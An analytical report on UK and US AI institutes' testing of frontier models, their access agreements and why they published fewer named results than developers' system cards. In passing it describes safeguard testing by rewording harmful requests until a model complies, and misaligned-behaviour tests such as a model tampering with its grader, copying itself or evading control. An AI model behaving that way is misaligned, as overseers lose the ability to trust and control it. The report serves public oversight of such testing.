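# Why public evidence of frontier AI risk came mostly from developers rather than government testers

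## Who tests frontier AI models, and who publishes the results?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before a company releases one, and often afterwards, testers check whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, how easily a user can get round its refusals, and whether it does things its operators do not want. The companies that build the models do most of this testing. Since November 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute (originally the AI Safety Institute) and an American counterpart in the Department of Commerce, which has been renamed twice, have also taken part, usually under voluntary agreements with the companies. A few independent groups run tests too.

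Different people decide whether to test a model and whether to publish the results. Developers publish reports, which most call system cards, on their major models. The government institutes tested many of the same models but published little about them for about two years.

### What the tests measure

A capability test measures what a model can do when a tester tries hard to get the most out of it. For example, a tester hides a string of text, the "flag", in a computer system, gives the model software tools and sees whether it can find the flag on its own. These "capture the flag" exercises feature prominently in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the UK AI Security Institute's methods in its first year. The institute also sets models written questions, which a second model grades against experts' marking schemes, and it compares how well people do a task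 with AI help and with existing tools such as internet search. A low score on any of these tests is hard to interpret, since the tester may have failed to draw the ability out. The institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

A safeguard test, unlike a capability test, measures how well a released model's safeguards stop it from helping with harmful requests. A tester might ask for instructions that the model ought to refuse, keep rewording the request until it complies, and record how much effort that took. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 illustrates the difference. It compares the launched version of GPT-4 with an early version that had minimal safeguards, and reports that the early version gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities. Readers need both findings because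 people will use the launched version, but the early version gives an idea of the harm that could follow if the safeguards fail.

Tests for misaligned behaviour examine what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. A tester might give it a programming task with an automatic grader and watch whether it does the task or tampers with the grader. These tests are easy to confuse with tests of capability. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and OpenAI reported the conclusion that it probably could not yet. This was a test of capability, so it left open whether a more capable model would try to do these things.

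None of these tests can certify a model as safe, and the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for that. The institute also estimated that a light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that the most thorough work, in which experts attack the model by hand, can take several weeks. A tester who gets a model shortly before its launch may have time only for the light round.

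### Developers, governments and outsiders

Developers have the best access to their own models and do most of the testing. In November 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that this was not enough because companies followed no common standard of quality and no one outside them, including governments, could verify their results. Speaking at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety, and that this "must change."

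Sunak's complaint was slightly exaggerated, because OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts, besides ARC, to test GPT-4. But OpenAI chose those experts, decided what they could see, and reported their findings in its own document, so the complaint was still mostly right.

ARC's part in that work is an early example of third-party evaluation, meaning testing by a group that is neither the developer nor a government. The UK institute uses the term more broadly to include government testers. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, now one of the best-known third-party evaluators. Such groups can judge a model without the developer's interest in a good result, but they too depend on the developer for access to unreleased models.

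Government institutes claim two advantages over other testers, which are that they have no commercial stake and can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and attackers. However, tests built on secret knowledge are harder to publish.

### The two institutes and their powers

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who stayed on as chair. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government wrote from the outset that the institute was "not a regulator", would not label any system safe and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work would not change.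 But the same release removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus and added a team on criminal misuse. This changed the institute's scope slightly, since its founding paper had listed biased outputs among the things to test for.

The US government announced its own institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, where Sunak said that he and Vice President Kamala Harris had decided together to set up the two bodies. The Biden administration placed the US institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It first gained formal access to models in August 2024, through memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. These covered major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard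 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it would stay within NIST, work through voluntary agreements, lead the government's unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and assess the AI systems of US adversaries.

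In autumn 2026 the institute took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By then it was in some disarray. It had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some of the rules for the centre's work are also unpublished. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

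Neither institute can order a company to hand over an unreleased model. Each depends on an access agreement, under which a developer voluntarily lets the institute test a model, with terms on what anyone may disclose. Once a model is on sale, an institute can test it as any customer could, and it can download any model whose weights the developer has made public. The developer's consent therefore matters most for pre-deployment testing, which is done before release.

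### Where system cards came from

The system card developed from the model card, a more modest document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a short account of its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Its two worked examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments, so there was no need to ask whether either model could help someone make a weapon.

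Developers later expanded their documentation from the model to the whole product, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on AI documentation, credits Meta with formalising this broader document, the system card. OpenAI had one for its image generator DALL·E 2, and its GPT-4 card drew on both model cards and system cards. The GPT-4 card covered weapons, cybersecurity and privacy along with older concerns such as bias. In it, OpenAI warned that the card was not comprehensive and that it had hand-picked the examples. Some companies still use "model card" for the same kind of report.

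Developers' model documentation follows no common template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and found major differences in scope and depth. In a wider set of 100 model cards, more than 90 percent included the technical categories it checked for, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

Publishing such reports was already a habit by July 2023, when leading companies also promised to do it. In the voluntary commitments listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to publish a report on every significant new release more powerful than the existing frontier. Each report would include the company's safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing and the model's important limitations. Companies would disclose tests of dangerous capabilities only "to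 the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company would judge for itself what was responsible.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, ten countries and the European Union, together with ten companies and company divisions, backed a plan for outside testing of the next generation of models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records the plan, says governments would share the outcomes with other countries where the model was due to appear, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", but it contains no commitment to publish them. The agreement also had no legal force, as TechMarketView's *AI Safety Summit concludes but was it a success* (2023) pointed out at the time, so nobody could enforce the companies' part.

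In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed a longer set of promises, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. They renewed the pledge to report publicly on what their models can do. They also promised to be public about how they assess and manage risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would share details too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors", including their home governments. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. A company could keep that last promise by stating that an institute had tested its model, without disclosing what the institute found.

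In the three texts, companies undertook to publish a report for each major release, while governments undertook to test models and share the results with one another. The UK institute's founding paper did include the public among those who would hear of its findings, but it listed them last and added the word "appropriately". These texts, written before either institute had tested an unreleased model, partly explain why the public learned mainly from developers.

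Because the companies' promises were voluntary, they could also go unmet. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still none. Google told them one was coming but did not answer when they asked whether either institute had tested the model.

### Where a test result can stop

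Suppose the UK institute gets a new model three weeks before launch, and one of its testers finds a prompt that makes the model give real help with a cyberattack. Even that finding depends on the developer's cooperation, since the developer could have withheld the model or sent it too late for more than light testing.

The tester's colleagues check the finding, and the institute tells the developer. This is probably the most useful step for safety, since the developer can fix the weakness before any customer uses the model. The institute cannot require a fix or delay the launch. It also has a good reason to stay silent at this stage, because publishing a working attack on an unfixed model would help attackers. If the developer fixes the problem, the finding describes a version the public will never use, so both sides have a reason not to publish it.

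The institute can next brief officials in its own department and the security services, and may pass the result to a partner government. Ministers can then prepare for what such models make possible. Nobody outside government learns anything from this, so legislators and academics have nothing to check.

A test result can reach the public through the developer's system card or through a report from the institute. In a system card, the developer decides whether to mention the institute's test and whether to give the finding or only say that a test took place. ARC's work on GPT-4 came out this way, as a few lines in a long document by OpenAI. If the institute wants to publish its own report, the access agreement may restrict what it can disclose, its staff may judge the details too dangerous to release, and the government above it may not want them published. By June 2026, the Trump administration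 had reportedly told the US institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

A published result can also be anonymised, meaning that the model is given a code name or its results are pooled with those of other models. Anonymised results can show how fast the whole field is moving, but readers cannot use them to check a particular company's system card or decide whether to trust a particular product.

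The UK and US governments founded their institutes so that the public would not have to rely on companies' accounts of their own models, but for two years the public still relied mostly on those accounts. The question is why that happened, and how much it weakened the evidence and limited what policymakers could do with it. Both institutes published few results from late 2023 to the end of 2025. In 2026, the UK institute began to publish results on named models more often, while the US institute stopped publishing its assessments.

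## How much did the institutes and the developers publish?

Test results are a minority of what the institutes publish. The UK institute, AISI, lists nearly a hundred posts on its website from February 2024 to late October 2026, and most describe tools, grants, partnerships or research methods. Any count of the institutes' output therefore depends on which kinds of publication it includes.

This count includes every test an institute says it has done, however light or thorough. A publication is a post or report mainly about how particular models, or the leading models as a group, performed in the institute's tests. It counts as a named result if its title, or the institute's own short summary of it, identifies the model.

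The rule for named results probably undercounts the UK side. In September 2025, the UK institute wrote about its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security, but its summary included only the companies' names and no model names. In early 2026, it posted a study of seven language models in simulated network attacks, again without naming them in the summary. Someone who read every post and paper would find more model names than the count includes. Still, a journalist or legislator looking for the government's view of a given model would start with titles and summaries, so they are a reasonable guide to what an institute wanted to tell the public.

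The count uses the date of publication, which can be well after the test, and covers only the models that a report is about. When CAISI, as the US institute was then known, assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it also published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Those are named results on American models, but the count excludes them because the institute included them for comparison.

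### How many tests the institutes ran

In November 2024, on the UK institute's first anniversary, its director and chief technology officer wrote in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models (Ilott and Leung, 2024). Eleven months later, a minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the number was over 30 (Narayan, 2025). Just before Christmas, the institute's new director still gave the number as "more than 30" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

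Publication lagged far behind testing. When Ilott and Leung wrote, the institute had published results on five models and named none of them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute identified the five only by colours such as red and purple. By the time of Narayan's answer, the institute had named two of the 30 or more models it had tested.

NIST reported in a press release of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. By that date the institute had published five reports covering seven models, two of them produced jointly with the UK. The larger figure is easy to misquote as 40 published evaluations, which would make the US institute look much more open than its British counterpart. Tom's Hardware's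 *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* kept the distinction between completed and published evaluations when it repeated the figure.

Dividing five by 40 does not give a reliable publication rate, because NIST did not say what it counts as an evaluation. A model that the institute tested both before and after release might count twice. One of the five reports covers three models. The DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment also contains a chart based on results for 35 models, so under a loose definition that report alone would account for most of the 40. NIST more likely meant full assessments, since the figure directly follows a sentence about testing under its agreements with developers. In that case, the large majority stayed private.

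The British figures are a little easier to use because they count models. But a model that went through a week of automated questions counts the same as one that experts attacked by hand for a month.

### What the institutes published

Most of the British dates come from the UK institute's list, although a few posts on it are undated and can only be placed by the posts around them. NIST's list for the US institute has no dates and omits some publications, including CAISI's assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking (a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), which appeared on a separate page. The month for the evaluation of three DeepSeek models comes from a copy of the NIST page at Longterm Wiki. The date for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

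The table lists every named result and the UK institute's two broadest anonymised reports. It leaves out narrower posts with no model named in the title or summary, such as the study of seven language models. "Unstated" means the institute did not say in its summary whether the test came before release.

| Published | Institute | Models | Test before release? | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
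| 20 May 2024 | UK | Five, anonymised | Unstated | Cyber, chemistry, biology, agents, safeguards |
| 19 Nov 2024 | UK and US | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Yes | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards |
| 18 Dec 2024 | UK and US | OpenAI o1 | Yes | Cyber, biology, software |
| Sept 2025 | US | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | No | Cyber, general ability, security flaws, censorship |
| 26 Nov 2025 | UK | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Yes for Opus 4.5, otherwise unstated | Misaligned behaviour |
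| 12 Dec 2025 | US | Kimi K2 Thinking | No | Cyber, software, science, maths, censorship |
| 18 Dec 2025 | UK | Over 30, anonymised | Unstated | Chemistry, biology, cyber, autonomy, safeguards, social effects |
| April 2026 | UK | Claude Mythos Preview | Unstated | Cyber |
| About 1 May 2026 | UK | GPT-5.5 | Unstated | Cyber |
| 1 May 2026 | US | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, maths |
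| Mid-July 2026 | UK | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | Cyber |
| 17 July 2026 | US | GLM-5.2 | No | General ability, cyber, safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | UK and US | Kimi K3 | After launch, before release of the weights | Cyber |
| 17 Sept 2026 | US | GLM-5.3 | No | Cyber |
| 28 Sept 2026 | UK | GPT-6 Astra | Unstated | Misaligned behaviour |
| 23 Oct 2026 | UK | Claude Mythos 5 | Unstated | Misaligned behaviour |

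The UK and US institutes released 14 publications with named models in three years. The UK institute published nine and the US institute eight, with three joint publications counted in both totals.

Neither institute published results for a named model in its first year. Two sets of results then came out within a month of each other at the end of 2024. After that, the US institute published nothing more on a named model for about nine months, and the UK institute nothing for just over eleven. The UK institute put out more than 30 posts in 2025, on subjects from sandboxing software to the statistics of grading, but only one names, in its title or summary, a model whose results it reports. The business magazine Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations from the institute, those of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That count was correct until late November 2025, when the institute published its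 alignment tests of three Claude models.

From April to late October 2026, the UK institute published six reports on named models, twice as many as it had published before April.

The American record for 2026 is more confusing. The institute published three assessments after the order to stop that Hsiao reported in June, two in July and one in September. All three were of Chinese models, so perhaps the order applied only to American ones, or perhaps officials made exceptions. Since the GLM-5.3 assessment, NIST has added only guidance documents to its list for the institute: one on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI help adds to what people can do. In November ABC News carried the Associated Press's statement that the institute "has stopped publishing its research," which fits the autumn better than the summer.

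The table also has no models from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Every American model that either institute made the subject of a report came from Anthropic or OpenAI. In 2024, Ilott and Leung named Google DeepMind among the companies that had worked with the UK institute on testing, and the company and the institute signed a wider research agreement in December 2025. Even so, no title or summary on the institute's list mentions a Gemini model.

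### What the developers published

The developers' output is harder to total because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each keep their own collection of system cards, some cards cover two models, and others only update an earlier card. But during the eleven months in which the UK institute published no named result, Anthropic and OpenAI issued at least six system cards covering eight models. Anthropic issued cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI issued them for GPT-4.5, for o3 and o4-mini together, and for GPT-5.

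The cards also grew longer. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers by Workroom Productions, compares Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5, which has six pages of assessment, with its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, which has more than 200 pages. This exaggerates the growth somewhat, because the 2024 document was an addendum to a longer card for the Claude 3 models. The six pages also cover only the assessment, while the 200 seem to cover the whole document. Even with a generous allowance for these differences, the later card is several times longer.

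Some of the new length covers topics that the older cards barely touched, such as whether the model is honest and whether it evades control. Other parts will matter less to a reader worried about weapons. Workroom Productions mentions, for example, a section on how Mythos Preview responds to an irritating, repetitive prompt, and a psychologist's analysis of the model.

Government reports are much shorter. The US institute's full report on GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long, and several of the others are single web pages. The difference in length reflects how many subjects each side covered. A long system card can deal with a dozen kinds of risk, while most of the government reports of 2026 deal with one. Length is a poor guide to value, however. The web page on DeepSeek V4 Pro reported that the model did worse on the institute's tests than on the ones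 its developer had chosen, a finding that is unlikely to appear in a system card.

Developers have also started to publish research on each other's models. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and released their findings twelve days after the US institute's assessment of the same model. This is evidence from outside the company that built the model, but it comes from a competitor.

### Where "mostly from developers" holds

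The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument, that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. The table shows that "entirely" is wrong. Whether "mostly" is right depends on the period, the country and the kind of risk.

For the first year, up to mid-November 2024, "mostly" if anything understates the developers' share of the public evidence. Neither the British nor the American government had published results for any named model, and the only British figures were for five models identified by colour names. The two joint reports at the end of 2024 were a real exception, since both covered several risks and used tests done before release, but regular reports of this kind did not follow. For American models, public evidence still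 came mostly from developers for almost all of 2025.

The US institute has, however, reported on eight Chinese models since September 2025, and the UK institute has written about three of the same models. The developers of these models publish their own technical reports, but readers can also find government evidence on how well a recent DeepSeek or Kimi model can carry out a cyberattack.

By 2026 the two institutes also differed in how much they published. The British institute published on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two of the strongest models of that spring. Developers still produced far more text, but the public no longer had to rely on them alone for evidence on that subject. The American institute has not made an American model the subject of a report since December 2024. Its results for American models have appeared only in comparison columns, which have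 become less informative. In May 2026 it published separate scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. In July the written findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming them.

The differences between kinds of risk are larger still. Eleven of the 14 named publications cover cyber abilities, so the claim that public evidence came mostly from developers is weakest there. Three cover misaligned behaviour, all of them British and the first from November 2025, so almost everything published on the subject in the two years before that came from developers and the third-party evaluators they worked with.

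Public evidence on biology and chemistry comes almost entirely from developers. The two joint reports of 2024 are the only institute publications that cover a named model's potentially dangerous capabilities in biology. CAISI (2026) checked how often GLM-5.2 refuses sensitive biological questions, but that is a test of safeguards, and the science benchmarks in its other reports measure general knowledge. No institute publication that names a model covers chemical weapons. The UK institute has tested models in both fields since its first year, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that leading models had "far surpassed PhD-level expertise" in them, but does not name the models. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular model released in 2026 could help make a pathogen has to rely on the developer's system card, if one exists.

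## Why did the UK institute keep most results private up to the end of 2025?

The UK institute never promised to publish everything it found. In February 2024, three months after it opened as the AI Safety Institute, it said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its test results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It would also keep the details of its methods confidential, because someone who knew them might manipulate the tests.

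These limits give the institute wide discretion over what to publish. "Sensitive" could cover almost any result that a developer or a minister disliked, and the institute set itself no deadline for publishing and no minimum share of results to publish. Yet when the UK government founded the institute, it argued that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI. Tests can be publicly accountable without being published, for instance if ministers answer to Parliament for them, but Parliament would then need to be told something about them.

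### The agreements behind the tests

The agreements under which developers hand over unreleased models are not public. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published a memorandum of understanding with each of three developers, but these are not the access agreements. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI in public services and the wider economy. One paragraph covers the institute, with which Anthropic would continue its research on capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, adds that the two sides may set up a programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from December, has the strongest wording, with the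 company agreeing to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models.

None of the three memoranda is legally binding, and none contains a term on publishing test results or on whether a developer may read or veto a draft. Each states that it does not affect any binding agreements. That may be a routine legal precaution, but any confidentiality clause would more likely be in such an agreement than in a memorandum. The public has not seen the access terms for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and does not know which other developers have agreed to such terms.

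Some terms between the institute and developers may not have existed for much of the period. Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary of a January 2025 government statement, says work was continuing on access agreements for testing before and after release. The institute therefore probably had no settled agreement with some developers more than a year after it opened.

Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test the company's most capable models. They also promised joint reports and publications. When they wrote this, the institute had published no result that named a Gemini model.

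### What ministers told Parliament

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had had access to the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), the official record, Donelan replied that the institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after release. She would not say which models, saying this was "highly commercially sensitive information".

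The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee tried again in its report of 28 May 2024, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. It asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release, what kind of tests it had run, and whether developers had changed anything as a result or declined to. It also asked which developers, if any, had refused access and why. The committee requested only a summary of the findings, which the institute could have provided without revealing any test questions. Reporters for Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* asked DSIT whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, but got no response.

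After a general election, the new government replied in January 2025, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to the lawyer Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*, the institute was still working with multiple developers, but the government could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. By then the institute had published its joint reports with the US on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the committee could read some findings on those two models. Whittaker does not mention the government naming any developer that had refused access, or any change that a developer had declined to make.

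The position was much the same a year later, in January 2026, when a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that the institute aimed to publish results where possible.

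For Anthropic, part of the answer was already public, because seven weeks earlier the institute had published tests it ran on Claude Opus 4.5 before release. A minister who declines to confirm something the institute has already published is probably following a general rule rather than weighing the individual case. The rule makes some sense, because if ministers confirmed access whenever they had it, their silence about xAI would reveal that they had none. But it also means Parliament cannot tell whether a developer's model did well, did badly, or was never tested because the developer never gave the institute access.

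A member of the public could make a freedom of information request instead. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on disputed refusals, does not appear to have published a decision about the institute's tests or access agreements, but it has sided with the institute's parent department in related cases. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the ICO let the department withhold material on ministers' meetings with Amazon, for which the department had cited commercial interests and the effective conduct of public affairs. In another case, the ICO let it black out parts of a report on national security grounds. A request for a model's test results would probably meet the same objections, though neither decision settles how the ICO would treat results for a model already on sale.

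### Commercial confidentiality and the fear of losing access

Ministers have most consistently cited commercial confidentiality, which is a good reason to keep results private for unreleased models. A rival would gain from knowing that a model exists, when it will launch and what it can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the AI Security Institute guards such information. The institute gives each main company and each pre-release exercise its own code name, and it divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named people who need to know.

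Besides an early copy of the model, the institute also asks developers for a version trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and their own test results. This improves the institute's tests but makes the results harder to publish, because more of the material behind them belongs to the developer.

However, most of this sensitivity should end when the model goes on sale, because competitors can then test it themselves. After that, the results that stay sensitive are mainly those that embarrass the company, and "proprietary" is a poor description of them. The two joint reports of 2024 also show that tests on unreleased models could lead to public, named results, presumably with the developers' agreement.

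Even if the access agreements do forbid publication, the government presumably had some say in their terms. It most likely accepted them because it had little to bargain with. The institute had no power to demand models from developers, and in its first months it had trouble getting them.

Two days after Donelan's answer in the Commons, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the UK institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had yet to do so. The committee cited this report and said that, if accurate, it was a major concern. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, took the report as a sign that voluntary agreements were "fraying", because three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access the UK institute had requested.

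The developers may not have broken a promise. Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit, had told the committee that they agreed "to work with Governments" on testing before release. That is looser than an agreement to hand over every model, and the committee itself referred only to a "reported agreement". Anthropic and OpenAI had both let the institute test an unreleased model by the end of 2024, so the problem with them seems more like slow negotiation than refusal.

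Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed the institute to explain how long tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which relayed a February 2024 Financial Times report. Companies asking about this would probably also want to know whether bad results would be published under their names. The institute was still trying to get them to cooperate, so it had an obvious reason to reassure them.

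The institute risked losing access to new models, even from developers that had long cooperated with it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though the two had worked together for years. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision caused concern in Whitehall. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* also raises the possibility that this was a single decision and not a policy.

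The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The institute had motive and opportunity, but nobody has produced a document in which it holds back a result to keep a developer happy. In 2026 it published several named results, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that the fear of losing access was mistaken, but the institute could not have known that in 2024, so it may still have been afraid.

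### Repairing models in private

The institute may also have cared more about getting problems fixed than about telling the public. When it published its first results in May 2024, it had already sent each developer detailed findings on that developer's model. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release, and that OpenAI fixed them all. It says these weaknesses would have let users develop biological weapons. This is probably too strong, since getting past a model's refusals is only one of the obstacles to making a weapon, but fixing the weaknesses before launch still helped the public more than a later report would have.

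Unpublished findings also serve the institute's other main audience, the rest of government. In a letter to the committee's new chair, Kyle (2025) described the institute's purpose as building evidence to help policymakers keep the country safe.

But wanting to fix flaws first justifies a delay, not permanent silence. Software security researchers often report a flaw to the company privately and publish once there is a fix. The institute could have done the same, and sometimes did in its joint work with developers on safeguards. The need for fixes also doesn't explain the unpublished capability results. If a model scores well on a test of hacking skill, there may be nothing to fix, and the public has as much reason to know the score after launch as before.

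Keeping most results private is also in tension with the government's own case for the institute. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told the committee that relying solely on companies meant relying on them "marking their own homework". Private government tests can address that problem for the officials who see the results, but everyone else still has only the companies' own assessments.

### Dangerous details and secret tests

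Some findings would help attackers. To judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the institute has to map how they might do it. *Early lessons* says this often requires highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might take them. The institute's partners are also cautious. Kyle's letter mentions the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, with which the institute assesses models' scientific abilities, and the National Cyber Security Centre. They may well have a say in what the institute releases, although no public document describes a veto. In late 2024 the institute was still working out how to share findings that touched on national security, even with a developer.

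This is a strong argument for withholding prompts, attack methods and experimental details, but a much weaker one for withholding a score or a model's name. The institute's May 2024 report kept its set of harmful questions private but published the rate at which models answered them. The two joint reports covered biology and still named the models they tested.

Publicly naming a model can still be dangerous while its weakness remains unfixed. If a government announces which popular model has the weakest safeguards, some people will use that one. This concern applies much more to findings about safeguards than to findings about capabilities.

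The institute's new emphasis on security cannot be the main reason it went eleven months without a named result, because it had named no models in its first year either. The emphasis may have contributed, since Kyle renamed the institute to reflect it early in those eleven months.

The institute has a separate reason to keep its methods secret. If a developer learns the questions, it can train its model to answer them, even by accident, and the score then means little. In 2024 the institute worried that public hacking exercises might already be in the models' training data, so its experts wrote ten new ones. The models did about as well on these as on the public ones, which suggests that leaked answers had not inflated the scores. The institute also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, because the questions pass through the developers' own computers.

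Anyone can use Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations, but its release did not make the institute's private question sets public. CEPA's article seems to confuse the two when it suggests that there was little secrecy of this kind and credits the institute with publishing its methods and findings through Inspect. The need to protect the questions explains why outsiders could not check the institute's results, but not why it published so few, since it could have published results without revealing the questions.

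### Too little time

Late access often leaves time only for automated tests, and the institute warned in *Early lessons* against basing strong claims on those alone. A hurried report that named a company could unfairly make its model look dangerous, or could cause harm by making the model look safe. The institute was also small at first, with about two dozen researchers in February 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* put the technical team at more than 30 in May.

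However, time pressure does not explain why most of the models the institute tested never got a public report, though it does explain why a report might be late or thin on launch day. The institute designs its tests and drafts its report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make, before the model arrives. It could also work quickly, since it ran the tests behind its first published results in April 2024 and published on 20 May. A short window before launch does not prevent testers from continuing afterwards. The institute's many other posts in 2025 also suggest that it had enough people who could write.

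### Publishing results without names

As a compromise, the institute published anonymised results from the start. In its February 2024 approach document, the AI Safety Institute reported that the accuracy of unnamed language models on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 percent to 60 percent between 2021 and 2023.

*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, the AI Safety Institute's May 2024 report, is much more detailed. It covers five models, code-named Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute set them more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology, and most did about as well as human experts who had web search and up to an hour per question. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often than the others. On software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, Purple and Blue succeeded 20 to 40 percent of the time and Green less than 10 percent. No model completed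 any of the longer tasks.

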